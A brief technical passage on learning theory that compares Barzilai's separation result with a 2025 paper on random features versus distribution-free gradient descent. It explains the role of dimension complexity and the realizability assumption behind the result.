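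Barzilai's result is compatible with an earlier one. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that whatever gradient methods can learn under every distribution, linear combinations of random features can also learn in the average case. Dimension complexity instead requires one set of features that represents every function in the class exactly, which can take far more features than the number of random features needed on average. Barzilai's separation assumes that the labels follow some function in the class exactly, so it doesn't show that networks can compete with the best hypothesis when none fits the data.
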